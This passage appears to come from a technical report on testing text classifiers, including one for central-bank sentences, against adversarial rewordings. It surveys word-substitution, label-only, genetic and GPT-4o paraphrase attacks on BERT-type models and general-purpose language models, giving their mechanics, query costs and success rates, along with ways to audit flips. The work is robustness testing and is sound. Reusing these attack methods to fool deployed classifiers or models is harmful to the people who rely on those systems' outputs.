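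By misspelling words, DeepWordBug flipped 79% of the correct labels on short film reviews and 86% on tweets about climate change. A spam filter should be tested against this kind of attack. It matters less for central-bank documents, since a press officer won't publish misspellings such as "tigtening". Random errors are a better test for scans of old reports, which can contain misread letters.

BAE and BERT-Attack take their substitute words from a masked language model, a network trained to fill in blanks. The suggestions are usually grammatical, but they can change the meaning of the sentence. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) gives an example in which BAE changes a "powerful" piece of filmmaking into a "short" one. Even opposites such as "restrictive" and "accommodative" can both fit the same blank,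 as in "inflation warrants a ___ policy stance".

BERT-Attack can also become very slow on technical vocabulary. It considers up to 48 substitutes for each piece of a word, so a word that the tokeniser splits into four pieces can have 48⁴ combinations, or about 5.3 million. Tuck and Verma avoided this by using a version that swaps whole words.

Attackers who have the weights can save queries by using gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would affect the classifier's loss (its error on the current label). If v is a word's vector and v′ a substitute's, the estimated change in loss is

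(v′ − v) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient at that word. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every word at once, so the attack doesn't have to delete words one by one. HotFlip uses gradients to choose its edits, and A2T uses them to rank the words.

### Genetic search

Genetic search keeps many altered versions of a text and combines them, so it doesn't have to keep the first change it makes. In GAversary, an attack built by Singh and colleagues, each version is a list of replacements and their positions. GAversary starts with a population of versions with up to five changes each. It scores them by how far the correct label still leads, then selects pairs, favouring versions with a small lead. It combines each pair by copying each parent's replacements with a probability of 50%.

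The program then mutates the results by replacing a randomly chosen word. The candidate replacements come from GloVe, a set of word vectors, and must fit with up to four words on either side. The program picks the candidate that moves the classifier's prediction furthest towards an error. It stops when a version changes the classifier's label or when it reaches its limit on generations. This search could find the two-word version that TextFooler missed.

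Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and A2T on film reviews averaging 20 words and on news articles averaging 43 words, which the classifiers sorted by topic. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Data and attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Similarity | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (84.2% before) | | | | |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 0.85 | 63 |
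| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 0.87 | 18 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 0.84 | 133 |
| News topics (95.1% before) | | | | |
| BAE | 81.6% | 7.3% | 0.93 | 123 |
| A2T | 82.9% | 7.7% | 0.91 | 27 |
| GAversary | 73.2% | 12.3% | 0.88 | 218 |

GAversary lowered the accuracy of WordCNN, an older and simpler network, on film reviews from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE lowered it to 27.6%. GAversary also changed far more words than BAE in every test. It has no limit on part of speech or similarity, whereas BAE requires the altered text to stay similar to the original. GAversary therefore had a larger set of possible rewordings to search, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from the genetic search.

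The query counts suggest that random changes may account for much of the attack's success. Singh and colleagues give the population size as 20 in one place and 60 in another. With 20 versions, 133 queries cover at most six or seven generations, and fewer if the program also uses queries to compare substitutes. A comparison with random replacements under the same rules would show whether this is true, but Singh and colleagues don't report one.

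They report about 5% extra running time, which holds for BERT against BAE (1,547 seconds versus 1,484). A2T took 400 seconds. It used gradients to rank the words, which helps to explain its low query counts.

All three attacks were much less successful on news topics than on film reviews. GAversary turned about 77% of correct sentiment labels into errors but only 23% of correct topic labels. An article about football contains many football terms, while the sentiment of a one-line review may depend on a single adjective. The IMF classifier's sentiment labels may therefore be easier to flip than its topic labels, though single sentences contain fewer clues to their topic than news articles do.

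### Attacks that see only the label

Some services return only a label, without probabilities, so an attacker can't tell whether a change has brought the classifier closer to an error. Label-only attacks therefore usually start by making enough changes to flip the label, then look for a version with fewer or better changes that is still misclassified.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, designed an attack of this kind for small query budgets. It replaces random words with random synonyms of the same part of speech until the label flips, then restores original words where the label stays wrong without the change. After that it repeatedly picks one of the changed positions and proposes another synonym. It calculates an acceptance score for the new version x′ relative to the current version x*:

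α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)])

The function π is the product of two numbers. The first is higher for positions where changes have often flipped the label so far, and the second is higher for versions with few changed words, high similarity, no added grammatical errors and fluent wording. The g terms adjust for how similar each version is to the original text. LBA sends a proposal to the classifier only if α exceeds a randomly drawn number, so it uses few queries on poor proposals but occasionally tries an unlikely one. The idea comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for distributions that are hard to sample directly.

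Guo and colleagues attacked BERT with three query budgets on each of four data sets. They compared LBA with four other label-only attacks and with TextFooler, which had access to BERT's output probabilities.

| Data (average words) | TextFooler's average queries | Query budgets | TextFooler's success | Label-only success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (20) | 110 | 50 / 100 / 150 | 14% / 52% / 73% | 91% / 94% / 95% |
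| News topics (43) | 255 | 100 / 200 / 300 | 16% / 36% / 56% | 78% / 86% / 88% |
| Yelp reviews (152) | 406 | 200 / 400 / 600 | 32% / 63% / 80% | 97% / 99% / 100% |
| Long film reviews (215) | 733 | 400 / 700 / 1,000 | 40% / 66% / 75% | 87% / 89% / 93% |

The label-only attacks succeed more often than TextFooler despite having less information, probably because they begin with as many random changes as it takes to flip the label, while TextFooler uses its first queries to rank words and then changes them one at a time. The last column appears to be a single figure for all five label-only attacks, because they share the same starting procedure, so it is not evidence that LBA's sampling raises the success rate.

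The sampling reduces the number of changed words. At the smallest budget, LBA changed 14% of the words in short film reviews, while the other label-only attacks changed 22–31%. In long reviews it changed 4%, compared with 14–23% for the others.

Guo and colleagues also attacked three general-purpose models used as classifiers. With 50 queries per short film review, the success rate was 72% against a GPT-4o model and 90% against LLaMA 2. Much newer models have replaced both, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

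### How queries grow with length

TextFooler's queries grow with length for two reasons. Ranking takes one query per word, and longer texts usually need more replacements, each of which requires a query for every substitute. If a text has n words and the attack tries c substitutes at each of k positions, the total is roughly

1 + n + k · c

The long film reviews have almost 11 times as many words as the short ones but took only 6.7 times as many queries. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the data sets also differ in style and the classifiers were trained separately.

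A fixed query limit can make a classifier look robust on long texts when the attack has only run out of queries. Asthana and colleagues allowed 500 queries per text. DeepWordBug succeeded on most texts under 500 words, but several attacks that start by ranking words, including TextFooler, failed on texts over 1,000 words. At one query per word, ranking alone would use all 500 queries on a 500-word text. This is a problem for whole speeches or contracts, but not for single sentences from central banks.

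### Paraphrases written by a language model

A large language model can rewrite the whole sentence, changing its structure as well as its words. *Sentiment Spin* (2023), an early example in finance, used GPT-3 to attack methods that count positive and negative words from a dictionary. The rewritten versions defeated these methods for close to 99% of negative sentences in Financial PhraseBank, a set of financial news sentences that people labelled by sentiment.

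Leippold and Can Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used GPT-4o to attack FinBERT and FinGPT, two models trained further on financial text. tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, a blog review of the version published in a journal in 2026, gives the details. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of each sentence, and the attack scores each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x by

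similarity of x and x′ according to GPT-4o / similarity of x and x′ according to the target model

A high score means GPT-4o places the two sentences close together while the target model places them far apart. GPT-4o then checks that the sentiment is unchanged, and the attack tests only the three best paraphrases.

This attack changed FinBERT's prediction for 30% of the attacked Financial PhraseBank sentences and FinGPT's for 22%. FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0%, and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. These sentences came from the data used to fine-tune FinBERT, so its accuracy before the attack probably overstates its performance on new text. On two other data sets, the attack changed 54% and 50% of FinBERT's predictions and slightly over 40% of FinGPT's.

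The figures come from paraphrases selected to cause errors, so ordinary rewording would probably flip fewer labels. They also depend on GPT-4o's judgement that the sentiment stayed the same.

According to tommijohnsen, FinBERT could read a company's loss that "narrowed" as positive but one that "fell" as negative. Both models also had trouble when a paraphrase gave two figures without a word such as "rose" or "up". The verb "fell" could cause similar problems in central-bank text, because it needs to be read differently for inflation and unemployment.

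When FinGPT made errors, it mostly labelled positive sentences neutral, while FinBERT more often labelled them negative. The difference would matter for an index of hawkish minus dovish sentences. In a document with 10 hawkish and 10 dovish sentences, the index falls from 0 to −0.05 if one hawkish sentence is labelled neutral, but to −0.10 if it is labelled dovish.

The review calls this a black-box attack, meaning one that uses only the target's outputs, while Leippold and Can Turetken call it white-box. The scoring requires sentence vectors from inside the target model, so "black-box" is misleading, although the attack doesn't need gradients. Anyone can download FinBERT and calculate these vectors, but for the IMF classifier an attacker could only approximate them with vectors from bge-m3, because fine-tuning has changed the encoder.

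The table compares the access and queries that these attacks need. The counts come from different experiments, so they indicate scale only.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries to the classifier per text |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | probabilities | 110 at 20 words, 733 at 215 |
| DeepWordBug | probabilities | up to the limit of 500 set by Asthana and colleagues |
| BAE | probabilities | 63 at 20 words, 123 at 43 |
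| A2T | gradients and probabilities | 18 at 20 words, 27 at 43 |
| GAversary | scores for each label | 133 at 20 words, 218 at 43 |
| LBA | label only | budgets of 50–150 at 20 words, 400–1,000 at 215 |
| GPT-4o paraphrases | sentence vectors and labels | at most 3 paraphrases tested, plus vectors for all 25 |

The number of paraphrases stays at 25 however long the sentence is, although longer sentences cost more to rewrite.

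### Whether further fine-tuning makes a classifier easier to fool

Many specialised classifiers start from a classifier that has already been fine-tuned. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied ten pairs of such classifiers and their further fine-tuned versions from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, including FinBERT and a version fine-tuned for the Federal Reserve's policy committee. They ran six attacks on both models in each pair, using 100 texts from each of four sets of film and product reviews.

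Attack success was higher after the additional fine-tuning in the eight pairs with BERT-type models, by 16.84 percentage points on average. Attack success fell in the two pairs with Electra, an encoder trained to spot words that another network has replaced. Qin and colleagues suggest that this training resembles practice against word substitution. That is plausible, but with only two Electra pairs, the effect could instead come from their tasks or training data.

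The choice of texts is a bigger problem. The models include classifiers for company reports, Japanese text and mixed Malay and English text, but every attack used general reviews. Qin and colleagues also define attack success as the share of all altered texts that the model gets wrong. If this includes reviews that the model already got wrong, a specialised model could appear less robust because it had become worse at classifying reviews. A test of FinBERT's descendant needs to use Federal Reserve sentences and count only those that the model labels correctly before the attack.

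The study also can't show what happens when a team fine-tunes a general encoder for the first time, as the IMF did, because an encoder without a classification layer predicts no labels that a rewording could change.

On average, 78.57% of the samples that fooled the original model also fooled the model derived from it (the paper's introduction gives 71.3%). A team can therefore use texts that fooled the public model as a quick first test of its own.

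### Predicting robustness from the training data

Attacks take time to run, so it would be useful to predict their success before training a classifier. Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, drew many small training sets from nine public collections, including news, reviews and banking questions. They described each set by 13 features, such as the number of classes, the number of different tokens and how far apart the classes lie in a sentence encoder's vector space. They fine-tuned a classifier on each set and averaged the success of four attacks on it. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict that average from the features.

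On test data from collections the forest had not seen, its predictions were off by an average of about 4.5 percentage points for BERT and 4.4 for RoBERTa. The method was 30 to 193 times faster than fine-tuning and attacking a model, taking 153 seconds instead of 4,808 in one example.

Attacks succeeded less often when the training texts contained more distinct tokens, and more often when there were more classes. The effect of class separation is less clear, because the paper's text links widely dispersed classes with greater robustness, while one figure caption links more separated clusters with greater vulnerability.

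The small errors don't guarantee good predictions for a new field. Training sets drawn from the same collection resemble one another, so the forest learned from many sets but only nine kinds of text. The number of classes may also be a proxy for other differences between the collections. Dang and colleagues report poor predictions above 10 classes, a range that would include the IMF's 20 topics. A team could use the method to compare possible training sets, but not to find the particular wordings that fool a classifier.

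### Choosing attacks and a word budget

A small set of attacks is enough if they differ in what they change. Tuck and Verma chose TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, BERT-Attack, which substitutes words that fit the context, and DeepWordBug, which alters spelling. Running TextFooler, BAE and A2T together would give less variety, since all three mainly replace single words.

A sensible set of rewordings for the IMF classifier would be TextFooler with synonyms approved by an economist, paraphrases from a current language model, and random substitutions under the same rules as TextFooler. The random substitutions show how many labels flip without any search. If the web application shows only labels, the team should add a label-only attack. Tests of a spam filter should also include character edits.

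The results from different attacks need to be combined sentence by sentence. In an invented example, a classifier labels 70 of 100 sentences correctly. TextFooler flips 30 of these, paraphrasing flips 20, and 12 sentences are in both groups. Together the attacks flip 38 sentences, so robust accuracy is at most 32%, compared with a limit of 40% from TextFooler alone.

The attack software should also stay the same across tests. When Asthana and colleagues ran the TextBugger attack on long film reviews, it succeeded on 57% of them with one library's version and 79% with another's.

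Attack results are comparable only if the attacks could change the same maximum number of words. In the TextFooler example, the classifier withstands the attack when the limit is two words and fails when it is three. If eight words can change and each has five substitutes, a limit of two allows 741 versions of the text, counting the original, and a limit of three allows 7,741. Raising the limit can only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, because it adds versions to those already allowed.

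A high success rate means little unless the limits on the attack are also reported. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 93.4% in tests that included FinBERT and Financial PhraseBank. By comparison, the GPT-4o paraphrases changed 30% of FinBERT's predictions on that data set. The gap doesn't show which attack is better unless both tests used the same constraints, query limits and way of counting success.

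Percentage budgets can also be misleading for short sentences. A limit of 10%, rounded down, allows four changes in a 40-word sentence but none in a seven-word one, so the short sentence passes automatically. It is better to attack the same sentences with limits of one, two, three and more words, and to report the success rate at each limit. Paraphrases need a separate success rate, because they may keep a sentence's meaning while changing almost every word.

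## Checking that a rewording keeps its label, and scoring the result

Attack software records a success whenever a rewording changes the classifier's label, but the change is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. Suppose an attack turns "The Committee does not expect to cut rates this year" into "The Committee expects to cut rates this year", and the classifier's label moves from hawkish to dovish. The new label is correct, but the software still counts it as a classifier error.

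A flip is valid if a competent annotator would give the altered text its original label. Raw success rates also count invalid flips, so they overstate how weak a classifier is.

A rewording can preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the classifier separates Modern from Early Modern English. A rewording can also change the meaning but keep the label, as in the first row of the table below.

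### One word can reverse a policy sentence

| Original | Altered | Likely effect on the correct sentiment label |
|---|---|---|
| The Committee will raise rates in March. | The Committee may raise rates in March. | Still hawkish, although a commitment has become a possibility |
| Further tightening of policy is likely. | Further tightening of credit is likely. | Hawkish becomes risk-highlighting or dovish, because banks are now lending less |
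| Staff project inflation of 2.1% next year. | Staff project inflation of 4.1% next year. | Neutral becomes hawkish or risk-highlighting if the target is 2% |
| The Committee does not expect to cut rates this year. | The Committee expects to cut rates this year. | Hawkish becomes dovish |

One bad synonym usually doesn't change the correct label of a long film review, but that of a policy sentence may depend on a single word, and an attack searches for that word.

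The same thing can happen in other specialised fields. In *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models*, Singh, Jindal and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers that sort complaints about financial products into four categories, such as cards and loans. They used the weights of one classifier to pick the words that mattered most and replaced up to 20% of the words with close neighbours in a general word-vector space. Accuracy fell from 88% to 65%, while replacing randomly chosen words lowered it only to 86%.

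But this comparison did not limit how much a rewording could change a complaint's meaning. The words that matter most to such a classifier probably include product names, and a complaint may belong in another category once "card" is changed to "account". Some of the 23-point drop could therefore come from correct answers that were counted as errors.

### How many flips survive a check

Morris and colleagues re-examined TextFooler, the synonym attack, whose reported success rates were above 80%. They asked people whether its changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answer was 3.28, below the minimum of 4 they had set. In one review, TextFooler had changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Earlier surveys had often asked only whether two texts were "similar", which people may say of any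 two texts that differ by a few words.

Morris and colleagues then ran the same search with stricter constraints. Swapped words had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and whole sentences at least 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They chose both thresholds from human ratings. A grammar checker also rejected changes that added errors. The table gives the results for BERT.

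| Data | Attack success, original | Attack success, stricter | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The limit on word similarity made the biggest difference. Removing it raised the success rate on short reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence limit raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

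Some of the lost flips may have been valid, because strict thresholds also remove good rewordings. In the invented TextFooler example about a "restrictive policy stance", no substitute had a similarity above 0.95, so a threshold of 0.98 would have ruled out even "high" for "elevated". Some altered texts may also have changed meaning, even though the average rating was about 4.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks using human ratings and found TextFooler generally the best. It also found that more successful attacks made texts harder to read.

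Later work suggests that most word-substitution flips are invalid. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) had three annotators vote on whether altered texts kept both the original label and the meaning of the part that determines the label. Only 20.0% of texts from a synonym attack passed, 25.5% from an attack that fills in blanks, and 31.5% from one that adds typing errors.

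Validity also depended on how much of the text had changed, as the table shows for film reviews. The first column counts characters for typing errors and words for the other attacks.

| Share of text changed | Synonyms | Filled blanks | Typing errors | Word endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% valid | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% | 32% | 44% | 94% | 100% |
| 30% | 20% | 32% | 26% | 100% |
| 50% | 14% | 20% | 6% | 98% |

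Each figure is based on 50 texts, so those near 45% have a margin of error of about 14 points. Even so, replacing one word in twenty seems to have produced an invalid text about half the time.

The 2026 attacks on Jev, the commercial decision model, give a similar figure for word substitution, although a language model chose the substitutes and was told to keep the correct answer unchanged. Before any review, the substitutions flipped 27.5% of Jev's correct decisions. Hu and colleagues then removed altered texts whose correct answer had changed, which left 69% of the texts and a success rate of 9.1%. These figures imply that only about 23% of the flips remained. For whole-sentence paraphrases, the success rate fell from 10.4% to 8.0%, and about 71% of the flips remained. A team that uses both kinds of attack should therefore check them separately.

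### What similarity scores miss

A similarity score takes little compute and works reasonably well on average. According to Morris and colleagues, the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses has a correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings on a standard benchmark. But changing 2.1% to 4.1% may leave the score high, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. A strict filter may also reject a rewording that replaces "25 basis points" with "a quarter of a percentage point", which changes more words but keeps the meaning.

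TextFooler uses word vectors adjusted to move opposites further apart, which should make it less likely to swap "raise" and "lower". The adjustment doesn't help prevent swaps between "policy" and "credit", because they are not opposites.

Chen and colleagues tested three common filters by sorting altered texts into five levels according to sentence similarity, grammatical errors or perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under a language model. None consistently matched the annotators' judgements. But *Elephant in the Room* found that its automatic similarity scores generally matched people's judgements of meaning. Both results can be true because a score can rank attacks correctly on average and still sort individual texts badly.

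The amount of change predicted validity better than the three filters did, so Chen and colleagues built it into their scoring. They measure robustness θ at several levels of change, start from the largest and update a running score V:

V_t = β · V_(t−1) + (1 − β) · θ_t

With their β = 0.5, the smallest change supplies half of the final score and the next smallest a quarter. A smaller β gives small changes even more weight, although the paper describes the effect the other way round. This weighting is sensible for typing errors but not for the synonym attack, where 56% of the texts were invalid even at the smallest level. It would suit central-bank sentences even less, because dropping "not" is a very small change that can alter the correct label.

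### What language-model judges miss

A language model can label the altered text. Guo and colleagues, who designed the label-only attack LBA, used GPT-4o for this and reported two rates. The consistency rate is the share of altered texts that GPT-4o labels with the original text's true label, whatever label GPT-4o would give the original. The "fully understood" rate is the share that GPT-4o reports understanding completely, which is only a rough stand-in for fluency. The table shows the results for texts that fooled BERT at LBA's smallest query budget.

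| Data | GPT-4o's accuracy on original texts | Consistency rate | Fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| News topics | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| Long film reviews | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

On news, the consistency rate is almost as high as GPT-4o's accuracy on the originals, so the attack usually preserved the topic. But GPT-4o rated fewer than one in six of the altered articles as "fully understood". Guo and colleagues give no such rate for unaltered texts, so the attack may not explain all of the low figure.

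The 66.2% for short film reviews is hard to interpret because a judge guessing between two labels is right half the time. If GPT-4o is still 91.5% accurate on altered reviews with a clear sentiment, the share that kept their label depends on what happened to the others. That share is about 70% if the others all clearly switched to the opposite sentiment, but only about 39% if they became unreadable and GPT-4o is guessing. Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label 50 short reviews altered with a larger query budget. The volunteers averaged 70.4% accuracy, which leaves the same uncertainty.

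A judge model can also make the classifier look too good. If GPT-4o and the classifier both misclassify "a limiting policy stance" as neutral, the judge will mark the flip as invalid and remove a real error from the count. Hu and colleagues found that their first reviewing model accepted too many altered texts and that a stricter prompt rejected too many, so they used a model from another company to confirm the stricter prompt's rejections. That design is reasonable for 7,802 altered texts, but a team with a few hundred sentences can use human reviewers.

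### Two economists who don't see the model's output

For the IMF classifier, the check can begin with a program that rejects rewordings if they change a number, add or drop a negation, or replace a term on a protected list, such as "tightening" or "accommodative". The program also flags changes between "will", "may" and "could" for closer reading. Someone should also look at a sample of the rejected sentences, since a rewording can change a number without changing the meaning, as when "25 basis points" becomes "0.25 percentage points".

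Two economists then label the remaining sentences independently, using the same written definitions as for the training data. They don't see the original sentence, its label or the classifier's output. Chen and colleagues showed their annotators the original text and its label, which makes changes of meaning easier to spot but also encourages annotators to agree with that label. Once their own labels are fixed, the economists can compare each reworded sentence with its original and say whether the meaning changed and whether a central bank could plausibly publish the new version.

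The batch should also include unaltered sentences and rewordings that failed to flip the label. Otherwise the economists will soon work out that every sentence has fooled the classifier. The unaltered sentences also provide a baseline. If the economists reproduce the stored label for only 85% of them, we should expect some disagreement about the altered sentences and not attribute it to the attack.

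Two annotators normally label unaltered text in this field. Shah and colleagues had two annotators label each of their 25,000 central-bank sentences, resolved the disagreements and added a second expert review.

The share of sentences on which two annotators agree can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

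The correction for chance agreement can be large. When Hu and colleagues compared their first reviewing model with labels from Claude Opus 5.5 on 52 altered texts, the two agreed on 75.0%, but kappa was only 0.14. These figures imply chance agreement of about 71%, which is what we would expect if both judges called roughly 82% of the texts valid. The stricter prompt had almost the same raw agreement, 74.0%, but a kappa of 0.41. Even that kappa may be too high, because the prompt was tuned partly on the same labels.

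A team should report kappa separately for altered and unaltered sentences. A much lower value for the altered ones suggests that the attack produces sentences annotators cannot label reliably.

Some sentences are ambiguous even before they are reworded. In a presentation on the Bundesbank's MILA system, Lieberknecht (2025) discusses a sentence about how more defence and infrastructure spending could raise inflation. MILA rates it hawkish when inflation risks are already on the upside. Lieberknecht then asks how to rate it when inflation is below target and a little more might be welcome. An economist who sees only the sentence has to guess the period, so the annotators need whatever context the original labellers had.

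The team should decide how to treat ambiguous cases before labelling starts. One workable rule is to call a flip valid if both economists give the original label, invalid if neither does, and ambiguous if only one does. A third economist can correct obvious mistakes but shouldn't force one label onto a sentence that supports two. The team then calculates the success rate twice, counting ambiguous flips first as invalid and then as valid. A wide gap between the two rates means the label definitions need work.

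### Correcting the success rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 sentences correctly and an attack flips 540 of them. The raw success rate is 540 / 900, or 60%, and accuracy under attack is 36%. An audit then finds that 45% of the flips are valid. That leaves 243 real errors, so accuracy under valid attacks is

(900 − 243) / 1,000 = 65.7%

The team doesn't have to label all 540 flips. If the 45% came from a random sample of 200, its margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, and accuracy would lie between roughly 63% and 69%.

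The success rate also depends on what happens to the 297 invalid flips.

| Treatment of invalid flips | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as errors | 540 / 900 = 60.0% | 36.0% |
| Left out entirely | 243 / 603 = 40.3% | 360 / 703 = 51.2% |
| Counted as failed attacks | 243 / 900 = 27.0% | 65.7% |

The choice also affects published results. Across all twelve methods that Hu and colleagues used against Jev, the success rate was 55.1% before the review. Leaving out the removed texts lowers it to 46.3%, their headline figure, and counting those texts as failures lowers it to 32.3%.

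The lowest rate, 27%, can understate the classifier's weakness. The attack stopped as soon as it flipped a label, so for 297 sentences it stopped at an invalid rewording without searching further for a valid one. The true rate for this attack is 27% if none of those sentences has a valid rewording that flips the label, and 60%, the same as the raw rate, if all of them have one. Leaving those sentences out assumes that the attack would have found valid rewordings that flip their labels at the same rate as for the rest.

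The way to find out is to rerun the attack on the 297 sentences with tighter constraints that block the kinds of change the economists rejected. For example, if the economists found that "credit" had replaced "policy", the constraints would forbid that substitution. Specific rules like this are better than raising the similarity threshold to 0.98, which would block good synonyms along with bad ones.

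Suppose the second run flips 100 of the 297 and the economists accept 80. The total rises to 323 valid flips, and accuracy under attack falls to 57.7%. The new flips need their own audit, because the search will find new ways around the new rules. The team can also continue the search after the first flip and collect several candidates for each sentence, which takes more queries but may make a second run unnecessary.

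The result is still only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since the search may have missed flips among the other 360 sentences.

### Tests that people write by hand

An attack also misses the opposite error, where the correct label changes but the prediction doesn't. If it drops "not" from a hawkish sentence and the classifier still returns hawkish, the classifier is wrong, but the attack keeps searching because the prediction hasn't changed. To catch this error, someone has to specify in advance how the prediction should change.

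CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) provides a format for such tests. Besides invariance tests, it includes minimum functionality tests, which are simple examples with a known label, like unit tests in software. It also includes directional expectation tests, which change the text in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction. The following five tests are for the IMF classifier's sentiment label.

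| Type | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The Committee is not ready to lower rates while inflation remains above target." | Hawkish |
| Invariance | "The Board raised its policy rate by 25 basis points." Replace "25 basis points" with "a quarter of a percentage point". | Same label |
| Invariance | "At its March meeting, the Committee raised its policy rate." Replace "March" with "June" and "Committee" with "Governing Council". | Same label |
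| Directional expectation | "The Committee expects to raise its policy rate next quarter." Replace "raise" with "lower". | Probability of hawkish falls, probability of dovish rises |
| Directional expectation | "Further tightening of policy is likely." Replace "policy" with "credit". | Probability of hawkish falls |

Invariance tests aren't enough by themselves, since a classifier that labels every sentence neutral passes all of them but fails the other three tests in the table.

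Each test can become a template. With five amounts, four names for the committee and five verbs, one sentence yields 100 versions, and an economist has to approve only the template and the lists of words. That is far less work than checking every output of an attack. But the versions are so similar that 100 failures may all have the same cause, and the failure rate doesn't measure how often the classifier will go wrong on real documents.

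A search can find problem wordings that the writers of hand-written tests did not think of, and these can become new tests. When an audit confirms that replacing "restrictive" with "limiting" flips the label, an economist can turn the pair into an invariance test and try it in other sentences. The team can then run the same test on every later version of the classifier without a new search or audit.

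## Testing across sentence lengths

A classifier can do well on 20-word sentences and badly on sentences of 6 or 60 words. An overall score doesn't show this difference, and most word-substitution attacks don't test for it, because they swap words one for one and leave the length almost unchanged.

### How length affects a classifier

Short sentences may contain too little evidence to classify. The ECB decision that Silva and colleagues use as an example includes a sentence that begins "But they continue to be tight because monetary policy remains restrictive". "They" refers to financing conditions, which only the previous sentence mentions. This sentence has enough other clues, but "They continue to be tight" on its own could be about labour markets. Short texts also contain fewer other clues for a classifier to use when one word changes. Pang (2020), in *Short Text Classification via Term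 Graph*, argued that small alterations are more likely to cause errors in short texts.

An encoder accepts a limited number of tokens, and the software usually drops the rest of a longer text. Single sentences rarely reach the limit, but speeches, contracts and hospital notes often do. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) set a limit of 256 tokens for a collection of English news articles that average 1,127, so the model received less than a quarter of an average article.

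Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, describe a worse case in Laya, an encoder that takes as input a text, a question and a list of possible answers. The question and answers take up space first, and with some settings they leave no room for the text. Laya then chooses an answer without any of the text. The software sets a warning flag, but a program that uses Laya may never check it.

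Some classifiers average the vectors of all the tokens to get the sentence vector, which can dilute a decisive word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "restrictive" contributes 4 to the hawkish score and every other token contributes −0.1. The average for a sentence of n tokens is

[4 − 0.1(n − 1)] / n

This is 0.31 for 10 tokens and 0.11 for 20. It reaches zero at 41 tokens and is negative after that. The effect is less regular in a real encoder, because each token's vector already depends on the other tokens. Many classifiers, including Haroon's, use the vector of a special token at the start of the text instead of averaging.

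A long sentence may also need more than one label. The ECB's "Domestic inflation has edged down but remains high" gives one reason to cut rates and one reason not to, and the IMF classifier labels it risk-highlighting. For topics, the IMF team's rule is to label the economic cause rather than the effect, so a sentence about higher rates straining weak firms is labelled as interest rates, not financial stability. Annotators need a similar rule for mixed sentiment, or the test will count disagreements about how to label it as classifier errors. Silva and colleagues report that their classifier seldom predicts two topics or two sentiments at once, but a classifier can label a mixed sentence with high confidence based on only half of it.

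A classifier can use sentence length as a shortcut. If the hawkish sentences in the training set happen to be longer than the neutral ones, it can learn to label long sentences as hawkish. It will then score well on a test set with the same pattern and fail on one without it.

### Sentence-splitting errors

Sentence length also depends on the software that divides documents into sentences. The IMF team identifies a document's language and then applies a splitting model for that language. The output for the ECB decision still contains errors. The first "sentence" begins "PRESS RELEASE Monetary policy decisions 12 December 2024" and continues into the announcement of a rate cut, so 8 of its 25 words are a heading. Another "sentence", at the end, consists of an address, a phone number, an email address and a copyright notice.

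Neither error does harm here, because the classifier labels the announcement dovish and the contact details metadata. But a fused heading could carry its own signal, and a splitter that breaks a sentence after "approx." can leave two fragments that no economist could label.

Some teams discard very short sentences. The IMF team instead trains its classifiers to recognise metadata, which is better because a short sentence such as "Inflation is rising" can be important. The classifier for topic and stance labels 6.3% of all sentences as metadata, while the one for audience and sentiment labels 14.1%. The two must therefore disagree about at least 7.8% of sentences, and a sample of those would be a good place to look for headings and fragments.

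To measure how much sentence-splitting errors affect the classifier, a team can correct the boundaries by hand in a random sample of the splitter's raw output, then run the classifier on both versions and count how many labels change. The IMF's hand-picked held-out sentences are less suitable because they probably include few that were split incorrectly.

### Accuracy by length band

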